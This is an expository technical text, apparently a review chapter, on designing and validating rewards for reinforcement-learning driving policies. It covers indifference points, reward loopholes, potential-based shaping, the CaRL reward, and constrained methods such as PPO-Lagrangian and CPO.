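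The second and third checks give a pass or a fail on a few chosen drives. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, or of gambles between drives, and the designer counts how many pairs the reward and its discount factor rank the same way. Without ties, the score is the number of matching pairs minus mismatched pairs, divided by the total. It runs from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for full agreement.

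In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If a person disagrees with that ranking but accepts all the others, five of the six possible pairs match and the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In a study of 11 practitioners choosing rewards for a small grid game, participants picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score. However, the score counts every pair equally, so a reward could score 0.67 or better while ranking a policy with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked. The designer should check which pairs are mismatched as well as how many.

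### When a realistic penalty keeps the car parked

The main objection to strict rewards is that they may stop the car from learning to drive. Early in training, the car crashes constantly. If the collision penalty is large enough, staying still yields more reward than driving, so PPO will train the car to stay still, and it may never gather the experience it needs to improve. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps its penalty for leaving the lane small because with a larger one the car tends to wait for the episode to run out.

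Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can use shaping explicitly and carefully to get past this stage. They add that no single lenient penalty solves the problem, because the size of penalty that stops a car from driving depends on how well it currently drives. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes every 5 km loses an average of 3 points per kilometre under a penalty of 20, so it does better parked. Under a penalty of 4 it gains 0.2 points per kilometre, so it does better driving. Once it crashes only every 50 km, it gains 0.6 points per kilometre even under the penalty of 20. By then the penalty of 4 is far too lenient and gives the car little incentive to become safer.

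They therefore suggest raising the collision weight on a schedule. The designer first sets the true weight, based on the risk people would accept on a real road. Training starts with a much smaller weight, which rises as the policy improves until it reaches the true value. In the example, driving stays worthwhile as long as the penalty is smaller than the number of kilometres the car currently drives between collisions. Because the last stage of training uses the true reward, the best policies under it are the ones the designer intended.

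PPO suits such a schedule in one respect, because it discards its data after every round and never learns from rewards computed with an old weight. However, the value network must relearn its predictions after each increase in the weight.

Knox and colleagues did not test the schedule, and they leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. The last stage looks especially hard. At one metre per time step, a batch of 2,048 steps covers about 2 km, so a car that crashes once every 2,000 km would receive the collision penalty of 2,000 in roughly one batch in a thousand and no collision penalty in the others. Much larger batches would help, but the designer would probably also need a separate estimate of the risk, as with rare deaths.

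### Looking for loopholes

The fourth check normally needs a trained policy, although a short trial run may be enough. If the car repeatedly does something undesirable, the designer takes a recorded drive and changes it as little as possible to remove the behaviour. If the original drive has a higher return than the corrected one, the reward probably contains a loophole, and the designer has to remove whatever encourages the behaviour. A typical loophole is rewarding distance travelled instead of progress along the route, so that driving 30 km around a roundabout earns three times as much as completing a 10 km trip.

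Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed any such loopholes and adjusted the rewards before publication. They count the racing reward that kept cars in the middle of the track as a milder loophole.

A 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive method of validating driving rewards. They consider it impractical to look by hand for behaviour that exploits subtle loopholes, because driving is so complex. They suggest starting from software that automatically generates dangerous traffic situations.

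*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tests a method for choosing the situations in which a designer should examine a proposed reward. In experiments with simulated designers, the situations it chose led to better rewards than situations picked at random or because they looked difficult. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, there were only two human-driven vehicles on the road, but the reward still led the autonomous car to crash.

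A designer can also look for faults in the reward function before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A program called UPPAAL then checks whether the combined model has the properties the designer wants and produces a counterexample if it does not. This can expose a fault only if the designer checks a property that the fault violates and the vehicle model is accurate enough to show it.

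### Missing, duplicated and unstated parts

In the fifth check, the designer compares the reward with a list of the outcomes that matter. If the reward omits an outcome, the agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for it. Using their own list of attributes, Knox and colleagues judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one. The rewards most often included time, collisions and progress. These judgements are subjective because, for example, a penalty for acceleration partly covers both fuel and comfort. The designer can add the missing attributes or, if there are too many, penalise the car's overall impact on its surroundings, although this carries some of the same risks as shaping.

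The sixth check is for outcomes that the reward counts twice. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. The designer can split the collision penalty into separate penalties for harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then drop the last one because the repair penalty already covers it.

The eighth check is whether the designer has written down the whole problem: the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers did so thoroughly. An omission is only a warning, but these details can change what a reward encourages. The junction reward in the table subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so a car that stays put until the 20-second time limit loses 1 point. The same paper used a 60-second limit for junctions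 with an obstructed view, which raises the loss to 3 points. All else equal, the indifference point would fall from 0.11 km to about 0.05 km per collision.

### Designing a reward by trial and error

The seventh check concerns how the designer arrived at the reward. In trial-and-error design, the designer writes a reward, trains a policy on it, adjusts the reward based on what the policy does, and repeats until the result looks good. All eight author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way.

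A reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the conditions of the trials. A designer who tunes a reward over short training runs may use it in a much longer one, where its effects are unknown. Comparisons between algorithms can also be unfair, because the reward favours the algorithm used to tune it. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a shaping term that the designer has defined separately. They also accept it when the designer learns something new about what people want by watching a policy's behaviour, provided the change to the reward reflects only that.

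In 2021 they knew of no research on the consequences of this practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) then studied it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a grid game in which an agent finds food in one corner and water in another, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

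The researchers trained agents on 107 such rewards with PPO and three other algorithms, then ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. If the choice of algorithm did not matter, the correlation between the rankings would be close to 1. It was −0.04 between PPO and a variant of DQN, and only 0.25 even between PPO and A2C, a closely related policy-gradient method. In a test of 5,196 rewards with a simpler algorithm, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. A reward tuned for DQN may therefore work badly with PPO, and one tuned at a given discount factor may need checking again if that factor changes. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score with no shaping.

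Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the game. In 53% of cases, the final reward was wrong for at least one arrangement of food and water, meaning the best policy under it was not the best policy for the task. A common mistake was to score how good each situation felt without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative scores for the other two situations. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 points at a time. Giving a car points at every step for staying in its lane risks the same mistake.

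Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers call this overfitting, although they required a margin of only about four time steps per 200-step episode. The share of invalid rewards is more troubling, because the game was small and had two advantages that driving lacks. Its true score was known, and the algorithms could learn it without any shaping. However, the study covers only one game, and most of its participants were students.

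Some systems automate this trial and error by having a language model write and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of them. In one round with PPO, eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm produced success rates from 0% to 89%. Such a search can find a workable reward quickly, but the study also found that policies with high scores could behave harmfully. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Among 67 policies trained to control a humanoid robot, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

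The only two raters were among the study's authors, but the force on the patient's arm does not depend on their opinion. Automation increases the number of trials, so the score used to select the winner needs the same checks as the reward. A preference comparison between a gentle scratch and a painful one would have exposed this fault.

### Rewards published since the survey

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey's scoring on newer papers. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues comes closest, but it does not calculate indifference points, and its sample includes several of the papers in the survey. Individual rewards published since 2021 suggest that the same problems persist.

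In the 2022 reward with the small lane penalty, a collision subtracts 200 points, while each time step at the target speed of 8 m/s earns about 7.9. After 26 such steps, the car has earned enough to offset a collision, whereas a parked car only loses points. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses many of the same terms, including a constant penalty to stop the car from standing still. It also subtracts 200 points whenever the time to collision is too short, which penalises dangerous driving considerably more.

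*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and stops therefore scores less than a parked car, as it should. But the episode continues after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than a parked car. The second check has to cover the ways a drive can end in the simulator, and a crash halfway may not be the most revealing one.

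*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle, and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a cyclist or leaving the road. From these terms alone, the indifference point for hitting a pedestrian is 1.1 trips per collision. The extra rewards for speed and progress would lower it. A separate safety limit could still make the trained policy much more careful than this reward alone would.

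Some reward values are still chosen by trial and error, such as those in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), which calls the process "empirical fine-tuning". *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) instead draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and gives it to the policy as an input, which produces a variety of drivers in the simulation. The policy has a different indifference point for each weight, so anyone using it on a road would have to calculate the point for the weight they chose.

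## Adding guidance terms to the reward

A reward that measures only desired outcomes can leave PPO with nothing to learn from. Suppose a car's only reward is 100 points for reaching its destination. An untrained policy steers almost at random and soon leaves the road, so its first batches contain no arrivals. The advantages are then close to zero for all actions, which gives PPO no basis for favouring one over another. Shaping terms provide useful feedback long before the policy can finish a drive.

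PPO maximises the sum of all the reward terms, whether the designer meant them as guidance or as goals. If the shaping terms give enough reward for behaviour that never completes the task, that behaviour becomes the best policy. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a learner rewarded for riding a bicycle to a goal and for balancing along the way. The balancing bonuses can add up to more than the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an actual case in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to circle.

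### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number called its *potential*, Φ, which is higher for more promising states. A car's potential might rise as the remaining route gets shorter, or each time it passes a subgoal. The shaping term for a step from state *s* to state *s′* is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

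$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The car gains points by moving to a more promising state and loses them by moving back. Over a drive of *n* steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) remains, which depends on where the drive began and which the policy cannot influence. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that starting point by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank. In a task that never ends, the term with γ<sup>n</sup> shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

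A task with three states shows the difference from an ordinary bonus. A car can drive from its start to a junction and from the junction to its destination, with each move taking one step. It can also return from the junction to the start, or stay at the start. Reaching the destination earns 10 points and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Driving straight from the start to the destination has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

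Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points each time the car reaches the junction from the start. Driving straight to the destination now returns 3 + 9 = 12. Shuttling between the start and the junction collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the destination.

Suppose the designer instead gives the start a potential of 2, the junction 5 and the destination 0. Reaching the junction from the start earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 points, and going back loses 3.2. Moving from the junction to the destination loses 5 points but earns the 10 points for arriving.

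| Behaviour | True reward alone | With the bonus of 3 | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the destination | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Circle between start and junction | 0 | 15.8 | −2 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Potential-based shaping lowers every return by 2, the potential of the start, so driving to the destination remains the best policy.

The condition on the final state matters most when a drive ends in a crash. Suppose the car crashes as it leaves the junction, loses 1 point, and the episode ends. Under the true reward, the return is −0.9, which is worse than staying at the start. But if the program calculates the potential from the car's position and leaves it at 5 after the crash, the car keeps an extra 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 points. The return for crashing is then 1.15, higher than the −2 for staying put. The designer has to set the potential to zero in every state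 that ends an episode, including crashes and any time limit that the program treats as an ending.

The shaping term also has to use the same discount factor as the training. If the designer leaves out γ and rewards the rise in potential, the car gains 3 points on the way to the junction and loses 3 on the way back. The loss comes one step later and is discounted, so each round trip gives a net gain of 0.3 points. Rewards for reducing the remaining distance often leave out γ in this way.

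Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added term that does not have this form may make a policy optimal that was not optimal under the original reward.

Designers can often convert an ordinary bonus into this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares adding the potential itself to the reward at every step with adding only the change in the potential. Under the first scheme, a car that stands still in the centre of its lane collects reward indefinitely. Under the second, it gains reward for returning to the centre and loses reward for drifting away.

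The one-step error in PPO's advantage estimate shows how potential-based shaping affects learning. Because the future shaping terms from state *s* add up to −Φ(s), shaping lowers the correct value of that state from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). The error with shaping is then

$$\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \gamma\left[V(s') - \Phi(s')\right] - \left[V(s) - \Phi(s)\right] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

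Once the value network is accurate, the temporal-difference errors are the same as they would be without potential-based shaping, so the shaping no longer affects the advantages. It helps early in training, when the network's predictions are poor, by supplying a first guess at the values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that estimate the value of each action. Shaping their rewards with a potential produces the same updates as using the potential to set their initial estimates.

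A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance would guide a car towards a dead end next to its destination. Because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it also preserves any fault in the true reward. If crashing halfway has a higher return than staying parked, it will still have a higher return after shaping.

### Penalising danger before a crash

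Many driving rewards penalise the car for getting too close to danger. Designers usually apply this penalty at every dangerous step, so it is not potential-based and can change the best policy. They may want that change, because a near miss can frighten a cyclist or a passenger, and to that extent the penalty belongs in the true reward. The penalty must still be the right size, because a car can also avoid other vehicles by leaving the road or staying still.

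Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) calculate danger from the distance a car needs to stop. Their penalty is largest when two vehicles are about to touch and falls towards zero as the gap reaches a desired clearance. When one car follows another, they assume that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. With their settings, two cars travelling at 6 m/s need a clearance of 7.4 metres, while a car approaching a stationary obstacle at that speed needs 9.7 metres.

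The experiments compare the full reward with a version that lacks only this risk term. In the lightest traffic, the term cut collisions from 35.5% of test drives to 19.6%, but drives that ended off the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3%. In the heaviest traffic, collisions fell from 62.7% to 38.8%, while drives that ended off the road rose from 0% to 12.8%. More drives succeeded with the term, but the increase in drives that ended off the road offset around half of the reduction in collisions. These controllers used DQN, so the results illustrate what a risk term can do but don't measure how well it works with PPO.

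In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested PPO on a simulated racing track with obstacles. The original reward subtracted 600 points for hitting an obstacle but only 1 point for a risky event such as driving close to the edge. They raised the risk penalty to 200 points, increased the reward for reaching a new part of the track from 1 to 1.4, and extended the maximum length of a training episode from 700 to 1,200 steps.

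| PPO over 1,000 test episodes | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Times the car left the track | 721 | 5 |
| Times the car drove close to the edge | 5,323 | 3,177 |
| Total survival time | 1,654 seconds | 3,706 seconds |

The improvement is large, but Wu and colleagues changed three settings at once, so the risk penalty may account for only part of it. Even with the new reward, the car survived for less than four seconds per episode on average, and it braked much more often than before. A DQN controller trained on the same reward learned to take no action, so it never left the track and drove close to the edge only 42 times.

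Other PPO studies have combined risk measures with further changes. Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving*, map the danger around other vehicles and include the map in the policy's input. They also change the network and the reward, and add a mechanism that blocks actions likely to cause a collision. They report better collision avoidance than the algorithms they compared it with, but this comparison does not show how much any one change helped.

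*Balanced Reward-inspired Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Racing* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mixes the reward for the current step with a running average of past rewards, instead of using a measure of closeness. The mixture is tuned to give dangerous bends more influence. Across five simulated tracks, the PPO car with this reward never touched the boundary, while a car with ordinary PPO touched it 17 times. However, the reward for an action depends partly on how well the car drove earlier. Unless the state includes the running average, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards, which makes the value function harder to learn.

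### The CaRL reward

Jaeger and colleagues took the opposite approach in CaRL and removed most of the guidance. They started from Roach, an earlier driving policy that also learned with PPO in CARLA. Both policies receive the true positions of surrounding traffic from the simulator, so neither has to recognise vehicles in camera images. Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, each of which compares the car with a target set by handwritten rules. CaRL's reward pays only for progress:

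$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

RC<sub>t</sub> is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the time step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each factor *p* is 1 when the car drives properly and lower when it does not. *T* is a penalty that applies only when the episode ends.

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
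| Distance from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| A collision predicted within one second | 0.5 |
| Harsh movement, measured against six limits | Falls by 1/12 for each limit exceeded |

The factors for predicted collisions and harsh movement last 500 steps, or 50 seconds. An episode ends early if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from its route, or stands almost still for more than 90 seconds. *T* is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 for everything else.

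For example, a car on a one-kilometre route travels at 10 m/s and makes ten decisions a second. It covers one metre per step, or 0.1% of the route, so RC is 0.1. If the simulator has predicted a collision and the car has exceeded three of the six limits on harsh movement, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, and the reward is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375. If the car hits something in that step, the reward drops to −0.9625 and the episode ends, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route.

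This reward still contains guidance, such as the factor for lane position. But the factors only reduce the reward for progress, so they cannot reward a stationary car. They can still discourage a useful manoeuvre, because the lane factor falls to zero as the car crosses a marking, even when the car is changing lanes to avoid a hazard.

Roach's reward function gives a stationary car the full speed reward at every step of a red light, because the target speed there is zero. When the light turns green, the car has to drive to keep earning this reward, and driving risks a collision. Traffic lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green for only a short time, so a car that waits through the green phase loses little reward and soon earns the full speed reward again.

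Jaeger and colleagues found a Roach policy waiting at a green light after about two million training samples. In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual. In one example, the car slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s before the light and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that the policy slowed down to catch the next red light. CaRL's reward removes this incentive, because a waiting car makes no progress and so receives no reward.

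### Reward design and batch size

The simpler reward gives the policy less guidance, and at first PPO did worse with it. The results changed when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the *mini-batch*, the set of recorded time steps used for one gradient step. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Each figure averages five training runs, and the range is their standard deviation.

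| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch, the policy learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car still earned good rewards for position and orientation, and any small change towards driving lost more reward than it gained. Such a policy is a *local optimum*, better than any slightly different policy but worse than some that differ more. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small mini-batches help PPO escape local optima because their gradients are noisier. Larger mini-batches average over more time steps, which removes some of that noise.

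They present this as a hypothesis, and part of the fall could instead be due to fewer policy updates. They enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much data in each round, but kept the number of gradient steps per round the same. If the total stayed at ten million samples, as in their other small runs, the policy received only a quarter as many updates. At the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, which suggests that it needed longer. But fewer updates cannot explain why the score with CaRL's reward rose.

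Larger mini-batches let many simulators collect data at once. Jaeger and colleagues ran 128 copies of CARLA with a mini-batch of 16,384 and trained for a week on one server with eight graphics processors. CaRL's driving score was 31 after ten million samples with a mini-batch of 1,024, and 64 after 300 million with the larger one. Comparing these scores with the original Roach's 22 overstates the effect of the reward, because Roach reached 34 with better PPO settings. With each reward at its best tested mini-batch size, CaRL led by only 4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from larger-scale training, which the simpler reward allowed PPO to benefit from.

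A rule-based planner called PDM-Lite still scored higher, at 73. It completed more of its routes and had few collisions, but it had information that no existing perception system supplies. It knows in advance which kind of dangerous situation CARLA will create and with what settings, and it has special rules for some of these situations. CaRL drove 31% faster on average. Its main failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light.

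Summing reward terms does not always trap PPO. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues trained another version with added terms for speed limits, comfort and time to collision, and twice as many samples. Its score in traffic that reacts to the car rose from 90.6 to 93.1. Each nuPlan scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so the policy cannot avoid driving at first. Recorded traffic may also hit a car that stops. A similar reward did badly in CARLA, where a stationary car can collect the added terms. A designer therefore has to test the reward and batch size together in the simulator used for training.

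### A learnable reward can still accept too much risk

CaRL's reward can be higher for crashing than for staying parked. A car that drives without infractions and crashes halfway along the route earns 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the crash, leaving 49. A parked car earns 0, with no penalty when the simulator ends the episode after 90 seconds. Even if a predicted collision halves all the crashing car's progress points, it still earns 24. Without that reduction, crashing earns more than staying parked once the car has completed more than 1% of the route, which is ten metres on a one-kilometre drive.

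There is therefore no indifference point for a crash halfway. On a one-kilometre route, *T* would have to exceed 50 for parking to have a higher return than crashing halfway. Knox and colleagues' comparison gives a rough figure of 2,000 km between collisions for a drunk teenage driver. Setting the indifference point there would require a *T* of about 200,000.

The driving score has the same fault, because a parked car scores zero while a car that crashes halfway keeps some credit for its progress. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that the policy with the best return would also have the best driving score. This works for the best possible policy, which completes every route without an infraction. The fault appears when the car can't be sure that driving on is safe and must decide whether to wait.

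Suppose the car is at a junction with half of a one-kilometre route ahead. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and a speed of 10 m/s, the rest of the route is worth about 9.9 points. Waiting ten seconds for a safe gap reduces this to about 3.6 points because of discounting. If the car crashes immediately, it loses 1 point and earns nothing more. Going at once therefore has the higher expected return unless the chance of a crash is above 58%. If going at once also triggers the factor for a predicted collision, the threshold falls to 22%, which is still far more risk than a passenger would accept to save ten seconds.

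The trained policy did not always take such risks, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles was about one-seventh of Roach's. In most situations, a car can avoid a crash with little delay, and losing the rest of the route is then enough for it to learn to do so. But the collision rate in a simulator depends on how often the traffic forces a choice between safety and delay, so a low rate does not show that the reward weighs the two correctly.

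In the nuPlan version, a change made for another reason altered this balance. Scenes last 15 seconds, and the original reward gave a car that finished its route early no further incentive to avoid a collision. Jaeger and colleagues found that PPO policies drove aggressively as a result. They scaled the original reward down to 40% and added 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps that the car survives. A parked car now earns 60 points, a car that crashes halfway through the scene and the route earns 49.6, and a safe drive earns 100. The reward ranks the three correctly, but setting off has a higher expected return than parking whenever the chance of a safe drive is above 21%.

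Jaeger and colleagues kept *T* small so that the reward would not penalise the policy for starting to drive early in training. This reasoning is sound for a shaping term, but *T* is also the reward's only explicit penalty for a collision. Potential-based shaping cannot correct that penalty, because it preserves the ranking of policies. A designer could instead train with the small penalty and then raise it in stages, as Knox and colleagues propose, or limit the collision rate separately from the reward.

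## Setting safety limits as constraints

A designer who cannot find the right penalty for a collision can instead state how many collisions are acceptable and let training set the penalty. The reward then measures progress, comfort and other benefits, while a separate *cost* measures harm. Training aims to maximise the policy's reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

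Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary problem a cost at each time step and a limit, *d*:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here *J*<sub>R</sub> is the policy's expected return and *J*<sub>C</sub> is its expected total cost over an episode. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, *J*<sub>C</sub> is the share of episodes that end in a collision, so a limit of 0.01 allows a collision in one episode out of a hundred.

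Such a limit would rule out a policy that always crashes halfway, because its cost of 1 is a hundred times the limit. That policy scores higher than staying parked under CaRL's reward. Parking meets the limit but earns no reward, so the best permitted policy drives and rarely crashes.

Because PPO needs a single advantage for each action, the standard solution combines the two signals using a *multiplier*, written μ here because λ already has a meaning in advantage estimation:

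$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \mu) = J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

This is the Lagrangian of the problem. The policy is chosen to maximise it, and μ is chosen to minimise it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing μ lowers the Lagrangian without bound, so that policy cannot be the best. If a policy meets the limit, the Lagrangian's lowest value is *J*<sub>R</sub>, at μ = 0. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

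In practice, as *AutoCost* (2023) describes, the program alternates between a step that raises the Lagrangian by changing the policy and a step that lowers it by changing the multiplier. The derivative with respect to μ is −(*J*<sub>C</sub> − *d*), so a downward step of size η gives

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The multiplier μ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. μ is constant during the policy's step, so PPO maximises *J*<sub>R</sub> − μ*J*<sub>C</sub>, the return it would get if every unit of cost subtracted μ points from the reward. Alternating PPO with these multiplier updates is called PPO-Lagrangian. With neural networks, the alternating steps are not guaranteed to converge to the solution.

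The changes to PPO are small. The version used in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) adds a second value network to predict future cost and estimates separate advantages for reward and cost. It subtracts μ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and updates the policy with the result. The average cost of the newly finished episodes determines the next change in μ.

Suppose the cost limit is 1, the step size is 0.1 and μ starts at 0.3. The first batch has an average cost of 3, so μ rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2, to 0.5. The next batch has an average cost of 0.5, so μ falls by 0.05, to 0.45. The table shows how these changes in μ affect a risky overtaking manoeuvre with a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +5.

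| Stage | Multiplier | Combined advantage | Effect on the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 2 − 1.50 = +0.50 | more likely |
| After a cost of 3 | 0.50 | 2 − 2.50 = −0.50 | less likely |
| After a cost of 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 | less likely |

With a step size of zero, μ would stay at 0.3 whatever the policy did, making it an ordinary fixed penalty of 0.3 per unit of cost. PPO would keep reinforcing the manoeuvre.

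The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the limit. It resembles the rising collision weight that Knox and colleagues proposed, but it responds to the measured cost instead of following a schedule, and it stops rising once the policy meets the limit. If the cost stays below the limit, μ falls to zero and training no longer penalises harm.

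### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built the limit into the policy update itself. Their method, CPO, extends TRPO, PPO's more complicated predecessor, so it has no clipping. At each update it looks for a change in the policy's parameters, Δ, that solves a simplified problem:

$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^\top\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta \le \kappa$$

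The vectors *g* and *b* are the gradients of expected reward and expected cost. The first condition requires the predicted cost after the update to stay within the limit. In the second, the matrix *H* describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to each change in the parameters, and κ caps the total change.

If the cost is 3 and the limit is 1, the update has to lower the predicted cost by 2. If the cap allows a reduction of only 0.5, the problem has no solution. CPO then leaves the reward out of the update and takes a recovery step that lowers the cost as far as the cap allows. PPO-Lagrangian with a multiplier of 0.3 would still encourage the risky overtaking manoeuvre.

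This quicker response requires more computation, because CPO's solution uses the inverse of *H*. Even a small policy network with two layers of 100 units has over 10,000 parameters, which gives *H* more than 100 million entries. Implementations therefore approximate the result iteratively, and *RECREG* (2026) allows 15 iterations for this. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that CPO's approximations often produce updates that break the limit, and that the recovery steps waste data.

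| | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of cost | Chosen by the designer | Adjusted gradually from measured cost | Recalculated within each update |
| Control on policy change | Clipping | Clipping | Cap on the change in action probabilities |
| Extra computation | None | Second value network | Second value network and a constrained problem at each update |
| Main safety settings | Penalty weight | Limit, starting multiplier and step size | Limit and size of the cap |

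Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after each update, and claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The proof assumes each update solves its optimisation problem exactly, but the practical algorithm solves it only approximately.

### Driving and navigation experiments

*Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target position among stationary obstacles. The vehicle measured distances with a laser scanner and controlled its acceleration and steering. The cost at each step was the vehicle's speed if an obstacle was within half a metre, and zero otherwise.

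| Result on validation tasks | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 96.25% | 94.5% |
| Collided | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| Average closest distance to an obstacle on successful drives | 0.61 m | 0.67 m |

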